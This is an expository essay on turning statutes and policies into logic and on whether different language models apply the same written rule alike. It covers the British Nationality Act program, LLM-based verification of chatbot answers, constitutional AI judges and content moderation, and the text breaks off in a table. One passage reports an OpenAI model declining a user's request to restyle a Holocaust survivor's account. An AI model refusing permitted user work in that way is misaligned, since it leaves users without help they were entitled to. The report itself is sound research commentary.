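*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logic at Imperial College London in the summer of 1983. The work took two months, and she had no expert legal help. The program is written in Prolog, a language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. To show that someone is a citizen, the program finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish its conditions. These lead to further rules, and eventually to conditions that no rule defines. For many of those, the program prompts the user for an answer.

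In the published example, the user wants to know whether a child called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks when and where Peter was born and who his father is, which a relative could easily answer. It also asks whether the father had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, a legal question under a different statute. The user types "yes", and the program confirms that Peter was a citizen. On request it can list every rule it used, but it doesn't record how the user knew about the right of abode.

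The Act also contains undefined phrases, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest treatment, which was to assume that the phrase applies and qualify the answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They considered adding rules of thumb from earlier cases, but left this for later work. The qualified answer is a modest result, but the user can see from it exactly what somebody still has to decide.

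Choosing the predicates took judgment too. Sadri began with "x is a parent of y". But later sections of the Act allow a child to become legitimate when its parents marry, which can change who counts as its father. The predicate therefore had to become "x is a parent of y on date z", and every rule about parents had to change with it. How easy it was to add a new section was "largely a matter of luck", depending on whether somebody had picked a convenient predicate earlier. Sergot and colleagues compare the encoded Act to a set of mathematical axioms, from which a mathematician can derive theorems rigorously, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

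In one clause, a technical choice could have reversed the law's effect. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as a citizen unless someone shows that the child does not qualify. Prolog normally treats a statement it cannot prove as false. Applying that convention throughout the clause would treat missing information about a foundling's parents as proof that neither qualified, and so deny citizenship to the children the clause was meant to help. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew what the clause was for, and they rewrote their formal version.

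### Several teams, one statute

Sadri's program does not show how differently someone else would have encoded the Act. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tested how much coders differ, using three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on encoding Australian law. In the first week, each separately encoded four sections of the Copyright Act 1968. They then met for two hours to agree on key terms, and in the second week they separately encoded three other sections. The researchers measured the similarity between two coders by dividing the number of terms (or rules) they shared by the average number each had written.

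A follow-up, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), used mostly the same sections. Eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned a method for building each term from the grammar of the sentence. They encoded some sections while the researchers monitored them, then others on their own.

| Coders | Shared terms | Shared rules | Terms after matching | Rules after matching |
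|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistants, no agreed terms | 4% | 0% | 40% | 17% |
| Three assistants, agreed terms | 58% | 1% | 85% | 39% |
| Two student groups, working alone | 47% | 18% | 58% | 38% |
| Two student groups, monitored | 89% | 87% | 98% | 97% |

The first two columns exaggerate the disagreement because they compare only the text of the encodings. In that comparison, "if A or B, then C" counts as different from the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", although they are logically equivalent. The last two columns were calculated after the researchers had tidied up names and structure (in the Australian study) or matched terms and rules that meant the same (in the follow-up). Even then, coders who had agreed on their key terms shared well under half their rules. Both experiments were small, and the sections differed between conditions, so the effect of the meeting or the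 monitoring is uncertain.

Some of the remaining differences could matter in court. The Act allows certain copying for "research or study". One assistant made this a single term and another split it into several. Witt and colleagues think the split fits the case law better, because an Australian court has considered research and study separately. The Act also lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to, and one of the three assistants encoded these as ordinary statements instead of obligations. For vague phrases such as "reporting news", the assistants put an asterisk in the term's description to show later readers that a person must interpret the phrase.

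The monitored students achieved by far the highest agreement, but the same researchers guided both groups, so some of that agreement may reflect the researchers' own reading of the Act. Coders can also agree with each other and still misread the law. Witt and colleagues point out that only the courts can settle what an Australian statute means, and that courts cannot advise programmers in advance. They cite the "robodebt" system, in which legal errors in the software led the Australian government to raise hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. The settlement was worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

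In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) compared encodings with the law itself. They gave 15 teams an excerpt from the U.S. Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to build a tool that would advise debtors. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Under the excerpt, bankruptcy does not cancel debts for fraud, for child support and similar obligations, or (with an exception) for student loans. It is undisputed that courts consider each debt separately. Yet only two of the 15 tools, one from each kind of team, gave correct and complete advice on all three types of debt. Several of the teams without a law student believed that people could escape a debt for fraud by enrolling as students.

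This part of the statute had no borderline cases, so the errors came from translation. In the mixed teams, the law student usually understood the rule and put it into an outline or flowchart, which the programmer then followed even where it was incomplete. Few of the programmers doubted the result. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 would have let court clerks use their tool to decide cases, but none of the six law students would have. The participants were students working quickly, and a company that has refined its tax software for decades would presumably do better.

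The excerpt's exception for student loans applies if repayment would cause "undue hardship". Six of the nine programmer teams copied the phrase into a question for the user. Sergot and colleagues handled undefined terms similarly, but the approach is riskier here because American courts have developed tests for undue hardship that a debtor answering the question is unlikely to know.

### Language models as translators

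A language model can now choose the predicates, write the rules and describe the case. *CPUNeSy* (2026) traces the common arrangement, in which the model translates and the solver executes. It notes that translating everything in one attempt is brittle, and that many systems therefore check and repair the translation. Amazon sells such a system, Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that want to verify what their chatbots tell customers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and an updated version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives detailed results.

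The system first turns a company's policy document into a "policy model". A language model splits the document into passages and writes a schema and a set of logical rules. The schema lists variables, each with a type and a plain-English description, and the rules use those variables. Experts can inspect, test and correct the policy model. From then on the vocabulary is fixed. When a chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using only the variables in the schema. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules ("valid"), contradicts them ("invalid"), or could be either true or false ("satisfiable"). If the schema has no variables for what the customer is talking about, the system reports that it has no translation.

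The paper's example is a park that charges admission. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says she doesn't have enough money. The total with the ordinary senior discount is $35.75, but the solver finds that she can get in for $35.34 by buying 15 of the park's discounted credits, even though using credits reduces her senior discount. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver is useful here, but it takes "senior" as given. The policy means someone over 65, and a visitor of 62 might also call herself a senior.

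To catch translation mistakes, the system has three language models translate the same text and uses the solver to compare the results. Each translation's score is the share of the three that logically imply it, excluding any that do so only by contradicting its premises. Unlike the text comparison in the Australian study, this method counts two differently written formulas as agreeing if they mean the same thing. By default, the system requires a score of three out of three. Otherwise, it reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows two of the competing versions, along with a situation in which one is true and the other false.

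Suppose the park's schema has the variables isVehicle and isMobilityAid, and the chatbot tells a visitor, "Yes, you can bring your scooter." If two models translate "scooter" as a vehicle and the third as a mobility aid, the system flags the answer, and the chatbot can ask which kind of scooter the visitor has. An and colleagues found that such warnings often indicated a fault in the schema, such as two variables with overlapping meanings. In those cases, revising the policy model worked better than rewording the answer.

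Comparing the formulas is stricter than comparing only the verdicts, which is all some earlier systems do. One model might translate "lorry" as something with an engine and another as something weighing over a tonne. Both translations would bar the lorry from the park, but they would give different verdicts on a motorcycle. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites recent work on detecting wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

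### What the 99 percent measures

In an interview published by All Things Distributed, *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Amazon's Byron Cook says the checks "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". The paper's figure is 99.4 percent, and it measures something narrower than accuracy. An and colleagues took 563 answers to questions about policy documents, about two-thirds of them correct, and ran the system on each answer three times:

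| | Answer was correct | Answer was not correct |
|---|---|---|
| System approved it | 169 | 10 |
| System did not approve it | 962 | 548 |

An and colleagues define "soundness" as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. The system made ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4 percent. In logic, by contrast, a sound method never proves anything false. Under the paper's definition, a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent, and An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention and needs a second measure beside it. That second measure, recall, is the share of correct answers that the system approved, and it was 14.9 percent. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent. Of the 179 answers the system approved, ten (5.6 percent) were wrong.

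An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval. That is reasonable for a help desk, which can send unapproved answers back to the chatbot for revision or on to a member of staff. But someone who reads "valid" on a particular answer needs the other figure, one in 18. The test may also differ from real use, because the researchers made most of the incorrect answers by mechanically altering correct ones, for example by deleting a condition.

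Compared with using one translation, requiring all three to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and right approvals from 317 to 169. The share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8 to 5.6 percent, so the requirement mainly made the system approve less often.

People improved the results by correcting the policy model, which nobody had done for the main test. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of this work eliminated the two wrong approvals and raised recall from 25 to 45.5 percent, though there were only 62 tests and about two-thirds of them were available during the corrections. The reviewers also found questions that the policy did not answer. For example, it offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. Stronger language models should make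 fewer translation errors, as An and colleagues expect, but Ryanair would have to decide this question because the policy does not answer it.

### Agreement between translators and what the rule means

When translators disagree, the rule or the vocabulary probably needs attention. Agreement is harder to interpret. If all three models translate "scooter" as an electric scooter, the system will report full confidence even if the visitor means a mobility scooter.

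Judging by Amazon's figures, translators do seem to share errors. With one translation, 7.8 percent of approvals were wrong. If three translators made mistakes independently at that rate, all three would be wrong together in about one in 2,000 cases, so one would expect none of the 179 approvals to be wrong, but ten were. The comparison is rough because some errors may come from the policy model, which all three translators use. Sharing that model also limits the method, because the three translations test how the models describe a case in the given vocabulary, not whether the rules in that vocabulary are what the company meant.

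People share habits too. In the bankruptcy experiment, all six teams with a law student recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, and five resolved it the same way, by making the courts' tests stricter, because they thought software needed sharp categories. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. Someone who compared only these five tools might have concluded that the law was harsher than it is. Escher and colleagues could see the shared error because they could compare the tools with court decisions.

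Some newer systems make more use of disagreement between translations. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models translate a rule into a logic for events over time, then uses differences in meaning between their formulas to guide them towards one formula. Before testing it, the researchers removed 48 percent of the existing benchmark data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. The system achieved 96.4 and 100 percent accuracy on two strictly filtered sets. These results are impressive, but they only show how well it translates rules with one clear reading. When the researchers turned to real driving law, the main obstacle was a gap in the vocabulary of basic statements used to build the formulas.

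Developers have also become more careful about what they promise. *LEANGUARD* checks the actions of AI agents with procedures that a proof checker has verified, and describes its guarantees as relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), on checking software, warns that its workflow is not end-to-end verification, since no formal proof covers all of the translations.

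A different kind of check compares the encoded rule with what its author wanted. Administrators of cloud systems often cannot tell from the code of an access rule who may open which files. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, present a tool that computes the set of requests a rule permits and describes it in readable form, rejecting any description that does not match the exact set closely enough. On the hardest part of a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39 to 93 percent. This check could still catch an error that several translators share, because administrators compare the result with what they intended rather than with another translation.

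A similar description of the second park encoding would show city officials that the encoding bars electric wheelchairs, and they could have it corrected. The method works particularly well for cloud systems because every request arrives in a format the software already recognises, whereas somebody still has to classify whatever arrives at a park gate.

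## Do differently trained models apply the same written rule in the same way?

A language model could do the classifying at the park gate, and some judges have already used one for a similar job. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* recounts that Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" and "physically restrained" mean. Supporters expect this practice to make interpretation more consistent, because judges would be less free to choose the dictionary that suits them. But judges could still choose the model and the wording of the question, so their interpretations would only be as consistent as the answers are across models and wordings.

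### Asking a model about vehicles

*Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (Engel and McAdams, 2024) reports an early test that used the word "vehicle" itself. Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced, whether each of 25 things was a vehicle. The list came from a survey of Americans by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, in which about two-thirds of respondents called a bicycle a vehicle, half called a wheelchair one, and a third called a skateboard one. About 7 percent said that a vehicle is not a vehicle, so some of the human answers were presumably careless. Engel and McAdams put each question to the model 100 times, with its randomness set so that the share of yes answers would reflect the probability it gave to yes. They hoped this share would match the share among people.

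When the researchers asked directly, the model said yes every time for eleven of the items, including the bicycle, and more than 85 percent of the time for a wheelchair, a toy car and a drone. When they told it to define "vehicle" before answering, its definitions varied from run to run. One covered any movable object designed for transport, while another required a mechanical device, typically used on roads. Yet its answers became more uniform. It now said yes every time for twelve items, so at least for those twelve, it made no difference which definition it had just written. When asked to estimate the percentage of people who had said yes, the model gave estimates that averaged close to the middle for almost every item. It came reasonably close to the survey only when it could choose among seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all".

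*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of 14 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) and GPT-4. It used 138 insurance disputes, such as whether cover for damage to a car's "accessories" includes a satnav, and worded each question in nine ways. Some versions ended in "yes or no?" and others in "no or yes?", and some asked whether the model agreed that the customer was *not* covered. After accounting for the negations, the verdict should be the same for every wording, but small changes of format led to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 Americans. The test recorded only how likely each model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", and newer models that reason at length before answering may be more consistent.

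*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) is more favourable. It tests eight models on questions about contract terms that consumers had not really agreed to. Researchers had earlier put the same questions to members of the public and to legal professionals from elite law schools, and most of the models' answers were closer to the public's. That is useful to a judge who wants to check an assumption about ordinary people. For the two gates, agreement between the models on a particular case matters more, and two models can be equally close to the public on average but still disagree on that case.

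### How to measure disagreement

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure interpretive disagreement by the entropy of a panel's verdicts. They show the same rule and the same case to every member of the panel. If p(y) is the share of the panel that gives verdict y, the disagreement is

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over all the possible verdicts. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose five judges consider whether a skateboard breaks the park rule, and four say yes. The disagreement is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), which is 0.26 + 0.46, or 0.72 bits.

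| Verdicts | Entropy (bits) | Pairs of judges who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 | 4 of 10 |

With two possible verdicts, entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, and a single dissenter among five judges raises it from zero to about 0.72 bits. Entropy measures only how much the judges disagree, so it is zero when all five misread the rule in the same way.

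He and colleagues intend the panel to consist of reasonable interpreters, whose readings rely on the text of the rule, have some legal or practical support, and contain no contradictions. With such a panel, high entropy suggests that the rule is unclear rather than that a judge is incompetent. In their experiment, however, the panel consists of five language models, and some of their verdicts may not have been reasonable.

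### Five models and 56 rules

Anthropic developed a method of training models with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In one step, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and developers use these verdicts to train another model. He et al. point out that two developers with the same constitution but different judging models could therefore produce systems that behave differently.

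The researchers adapted 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. The original principles were used to compare two answers, for instance by choosing the one that most encourages freedom and equality. They rewrote each principle as a requirement that a single answer either meets or fails. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, two of Google's Gemma models and one of Meta's Llama models then each judged whether chatbots had complied with these rules in 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

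For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, it failed in more than 85 percent. One requires an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, and the other to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Five judges can often fail to be unanimous even when any two of them usually agree. If each judge departed from a common answer independently in 13 percent of cases, the panel would split about half the time, but any two judges would still agree 77 percent of the time. The result for most of the 20 rules is therefore compatible with fairly good agreement between pairs of models. The two worst rules are closer to chance, since five judges deciding by coin toss would split in 94 percent of cases, not much more than the 85 percent for those rules.

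The change from comparisons to requirements may have caused some of this. Suppose a chatbot gives a user a spreadsheet formula, and two judges must decide whether the answer indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. One might say no, because the answer does not mention humanity, and the other yes, because nothing in it is against humanity's interests. They would be disagreeing about whether the rule applies to spreadsheets. He et al. note that Anthropic's Constitutional AI method has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies to a situation. An ontology would not supply this step either, unless somebody wrote the rule's scope into it.

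He and his colleagues also tested whether the models favour broad or narrow readings. A rule to "minimize harm", for example, might cover only physical harm, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. Each model judged the conversations three times: with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule broadly, in line with its purpose, and with an instruction to read it narrowly, by its text. The researchers kept the cases where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts and checked which verdict the model had reached without guidance.

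All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, but some much more than others. The leaning also depended on the rule. Broad readings entirely dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, while most of the models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. A company that tested a model on the first rule would therefore have a poor idea of how it would read the second. In terms of Hart and Fuller's dispute, each model has a default position on how much purpose counts, and nobody wrote that position down. (He and colleagues reduced the disagreement by rewording rules and by telling the judges how to interpret them.)

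### Three judges and the Model Spec

The rules from Claude's constitution are short and vague, so a longer document might produce more agreement. OpenAI publishes a longer one, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full Model Spec to three leading models of the time: Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it, and could also answer that a case was ambiguous.

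Claude found a problem with 48 percent of the responses, Gemini with 37 percent and o3 with 36 percent. Claude and o3 agreed on 68 percent of the cases, Claude and Gemini on 72 percent, and o3 and Gemini on 77 percent.

Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for that. On average, the judges found a problem 40 percent of the time. If they had flagged problems at random at that rate, two of them would have agreed in 0.4² + 0.6², or 52 percent, of cases. They agreed in 72 percent, 20 of the possible 48 points above chance. Dividing 20 by 48 gives a kappa of 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, and researchers conventionally call 0.42 moderate.

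In one case, a parent asked the OpenAI model for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. Because nothing in the curriculum was false, o3 judged it compliant, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a user asked the OpenAI model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back politely, as a conscientious employee might. Claude objected, citing a passage that allows users to have their own material transformed.

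The home-schooling case is a dispute about what "factual" requires, much like a dispute about what counts as a vehicle. In the Holocaust case, the judges understood the request and the response in the same way but gave priority to different passages. Better definitions might help with the first case, but for the second, the rules need an order of priority.

OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values and dropped much of its detailed style guidance (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). The kappa of 0.42 therefore measures agreement between older judges applying an older version of the text.

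### A platform's rules on ordinary posts

More recent models agreed much better when they applied a social network's rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) built ModerationBench from 4,000 Bluesky posts. They gave several models a policy with 177 rules, consisting of definitions of eleven labels (such as "rude", "porn" and "safe"), the reasons for the policy, and detailed instructions with exceptions. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' instructions, so for the details the researchers used the rules of a commercial tool that applies some of Bluesky's labels.

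They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance better than kappa does when most items receive the same label. For Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, AC1 was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and higher on the other posts. By the usual formula, 0.78 means the two models chose the same label for roughly four posts in five. The three judges of the Model Spec would have scored about 0.47 on this measure.

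The remaining disagreements followed a pattern. Qwen often applied the label "porn" to posts that Gemma had called "sexual" or "figurative" (Bluesky's label for drawn or otherwise non-photographic material), and it often applied "safe" to posts that Gemma had called "rude". Majumdar and colleagues also asked both models to cite the rules that supported their labels. How often the two models cited each rule was more similar when their labels matched (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they differed (0.58).

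The lower figure is partly expected, since a model that has chosen "porn" will naturally cite the definition of porn. The citations for rudeness are more informative. Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude", while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions to it, so the two models seem to disagree about whether an exception applies, even though they read the same rule.

Two of the researchers then compared the labels in each disagreement. When Gemma had chosen "sexual" and Qwen "porn", they preferred Gemma's label 89 percent of the time, so most of these disagreements look like mistakes by Qwen. When the choice was between "rude" and "safe", the two researchers agreed on the better label in only 40 percent of cases. Since both had studied the policy closely, it seems unfair to call either model wrong in those cases.

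Majumdar and colleagues also tried teaching the policy through past decisions instead of instructions. They compare the two approaches to common law and civil law. In the best version, they gave each model ten typical posts for every label Bluesky applies, along with ten safe ones. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that broke the rules with the share of violations that the model caught. On randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with instructions. But the examples made Gemma flag more posts. It caught 92 percent of violations instead of 67 percent, while the share of its flags that were right fell from 42 to 31 percent. Examples also worked badly for the Qwen models and made Gemma about six and a half times slower.

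Neither method made the models equally strict. With the full written policy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 flagged about one and a half times as many of the random posts as Gemini did. Both left nearly all of the posts unflagged, as they should have, since people judged only 2.7 percent of them unsafe. Models can therefore easily reach high agreement on such posts while differing greatly on the few that may be unsafe.

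### Does a definition of hate speech help?

An ontology mainly adds a shared definition to a rule. Studies of hate speech test fairly directly how such a definition affects a learned system, because researchers can ask a model to classify the same posts with and without the definition.

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested seven models on four collections of posts, each with its own definition. One definition, for example, excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Giving a model the definition significantly improved its agreement with the human labels in eight of the 28 combinations of model and collection, and significantly reduced it in another eight. The other twelve results were inconclusive. One model, trained specifically to apply whatever policy a user supplies, did worse with the definition on three of the four collections.

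The definitions affected the models' verdicts, changing between 2.8 and 28 percent of them in the six configurations built for structured decisions. On one collection, a small model changed its verdict on 21 percent of the posts, correcting 7 percent and getting another 14 percent wrong.

Paschalides and colleagues also broke each definition into separate questions and combined the answers with a fixed rule. For three of the collections, a post counted as hate speech only if it targeted people for belonging to a group and was also abusive. An ontology does something close to this when it defines Vehicle as anything that has wheels and is for transport. On HateCheck, a collection of purpose-written test sentences, the method improved none of the ten results and worsened three, and the share of hateful sentences that one model caught fell from 76 to 17 percent. On the other three collections,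 it improved 6 of 30 results and worsened 11. When every condition must hold, a model that reads one of them too strictly will reject cases it would have recognised by applying the definition as a whole. A reviewer can at least see from the separate answers which condition decided the verdict.

An earlier study helps explain why the same definition can help one model and harm another. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions, identified 14 elements that the definitions combine in different ways, and tested various combinations on three small models. Llama-3 tended to label harmless text as hate speech, and adding a definition made it do so more often. Mistral tended to miss hate speech, but adding a definition made it less likely to flag harmless text. On HateCheck, the dataset's own definition lowered Llama-3's score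 from 85 to 77 and raised the score of a third model, Flan-T5, from 72 to 76.

Particular clauses had more predictable effects. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral that an offensive remark about someone's personality or opinions is not hate speech, its error rate on harmless but misleading sentences fell from 35 to 23 percent, but its error rate on hate speech with altered spellings rose from 21 to 29 percent.

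A definition can also change a model's explanations more than its decisions, as Chance and Chang (2026) found in *Policy Over Purpose*. They studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted community use among themselves with pride or affection. Community members had labelled 300 posts as reclaimed or derogatory. Adding definitions of the two categories to the prompt improved some models' results and worsened those of Llama 3 and one other model. But all the models that wrote explanations adopted the definitions' vocabulary, even when they used it to explain the opposite label. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the prompt, became one of the most distinctive terms in explanations of why a post was derogatory.

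Chance and Chang also found that different models gave very similar explanations, even when their verdicts differed. The similarity measure tends to give high scores to any texts on the same subject, so the exact score means little. But an auditor who read such explanations could easily conclude that two systems were applying the same policy in the same way.

These hate-speech studies compare models with human labels, not with each other, so they do not directly measure whether a shared definition brings models closer together. Paschalides and colleagues also acknowledge that the people who applied the labels may not have followed the definition. A model that followed it exactly could then score worse. For one dataset, the researchers had to borrow a definition from an earlier project.

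### Noise, mistakes or different readings?

Disagreement between models seems too systematic to be random, so it may reflect different interpretations of a rule. Random variation would not make one model consistently prefer "porn" where another prefers "sexual", or make most models read one rule narrowly and another broadly. Majumdar and colleagues also set the models' randomness to zero, and 95 to 96 percent of a model's labels stayed the same when it received more or less of the policy.

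A model may give the same answer every time to one wording of a question and the opposite answer to an equivalent one, as happened in the insurance disputes. Repeated runs of a single wording do not reveal this instability. He and colleagues kept each rule's wording fixed when they compared the models without guidance, so paraphrasing the rules might remove some of the splits they recorded and create others.

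The answer format can also make models appear to disagree. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models used these options in at least 48 percent of cases, and one used them every time. If two such models must answer yes or no, a slight difference between them can look like a firm disagreement. The questions were about general values, not rules, so the effect on verdicts about rules may be smaller. Zhang and colleagues allowed "ambiguous" as a verdict, but counted it together with "non-compliant".

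Some disagreements, including most of those between "sexual" and "porn", are plain errors, and better models should make fewer of them. In the study by Melis and colleagues, Llama-3 misclassified 94 percent of the sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 out of 1 on HateCheck as a whole, but only 0.68 on real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Real comments are harder to understand without their context, and the people who label them make mistakes, but many also fall in the penumbra of any definition, where more capable models may still disagree.

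Zhang and colleagues checked examples of disagreement over the Model Spec and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversight. But they designed the scenarios to be difficult. Each one forces a choice between two values, so following one part of the Spec may mean neglecting another. The results also depended heavily on which scenarios they selected. All five of OpenAI's models passed the judges' majority vote in 76 percent of a random sample, but in only 18 percent of the scenarios where those five had behaved most differently. The kappa of 0.42 therefore does not show how often the judges would disagree about ordinary requests.

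Neither objection applies to the experiment by He and colleagues, who tested one rule at a time on ordinary conversations, but their rules were vague and their models fairly small. ModerationBench used newer models, more detailed rules and real posts, and found the most agreement. Detailed rules and better models probably both increase agreement, but no study has varied them separately.

Two recent models from the same company can apply the same definition very differently. Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the same definition of hate speech and the same 1,924 posts from Twitter and Gab, a network with little moderation. Luna caught 94 percent of the posts that people had labelled as hate speech, but only 49 percent of its flags were right. Sol caught 78 percent, and 64 percent of its flags were right. These figures imply that Luna labelled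 about 59 percent of all the posts as hate speech and Sol about 38 percent. We can't tell from their verdicts alone whether the two models have different concepts of hate speech, or have much the same concept but require different amounts of evidence before applying it.

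## Do differently trained networks form the same concepts, and do those concepts stay put?

Someone would have to look inside GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna to tell whether they have different concepts of hate speech or only different thresholds. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's models, but they can with networks that anyone can download. Each layer of a network turns an input, such as a post or a photograph, into a list of numbers, often thousands long. This list is the layer's activity, and researchers have several ways to find concepts in it.

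### Reading a concept from a network's activity

The simplest tool is a linear probe. To test whether a network distinguishes vehicles from other things, a researcher can run a thousand labelled photographs through it and record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, x, for each photograph. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b such that w·x + b is positive for the vehicles and negative for everything else, where w·x is the sum of each number in x multiplied by its corresponding weight. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the score w·x + b increases the further a photograph's activity lies along it. If the probe also classifies new photographs correctly, the activity contains enough information to pick out vehicles.

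A probe can find only the categories that a researcher thought to look for. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, also warn that a powerful probe with enough data may do equally well on quite different networks. They therefore trained their own probe only to separate names, dates and quantities from other phrases, and let it sort them into as many as 32 classes of its own. In ELMo, a language network from 2018, the classes included a clear one for people. In BERT, from the same year, the probe grouped people with countries and nationalities. BERT's activity still contained the information needed to sort such phrases by type. A probe trained directly on the human labels scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.48 for the classes that their probe found.

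A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rewrite the activity as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each feature has a direction dᵢ and a non-negative strength fᵢ, which depends on the input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, so that most of them are zero for any one input. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature accordingly, for example as "vehicles".

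The features an SAE finds depend on what varies in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing a network's activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every vehicle in the photographs has a number plate, an SAE may find a single feature for both. Finding out whether that feature stands for "vehicle" or "has a number plate" would require showing the network a vehicle without a plate, such as a go-kart.

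### What counts as a change?

Researchers can compare two separately trained networks for evidence on whether two gates share a concept of "vehicle". To find out whether one gate keeps its concept, they can compare snapshots of a network during training, or a finished model before and after an update. In each case, they look for differences in the representation.

Machine-learning engineers usually use "concept drift" to mean a change in P(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x, rather than a change in a network's representations. Suppose the park wardens used to turn away nine skateboards in ten and now turn away two. The probability of "barred" given a skateboard has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2. If nobody has updated the network at the gate, it still represents skateboards as it did before, so its verdicts are out of date. An update can also change how the network represents skateboards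 while the wardens go on as before. Retraining on the wardens' recent decisions may bring the network's verdicts up to date but also change its representation of skateboards.

### A concept rotated by 60 degrees

A network's representation of a concept can change while the concept stays the same. Suppose a layer has only two numbers. In the old network, the first measures how much an object resembles a vehicle and the second measures its size. The old probe uses only the first number, so its weights are (1, 0), and it classifies anything above zero as a vehicle. The new network has the same encoding, but with the whole space rotated by 60 degrees. The direction for "vehicle" is now (cos 60°, sin 60°), or about (0.5, 0.87). The cosine between the old and new directions is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5.

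| | Old activity | New activity | Old probe on new activity | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (2, 2) | (−0.73, 2.73) | −0.73 | 2 |
| Pram | (−1, −2) | (1.23, −1.87) | 1.23 | −1 |

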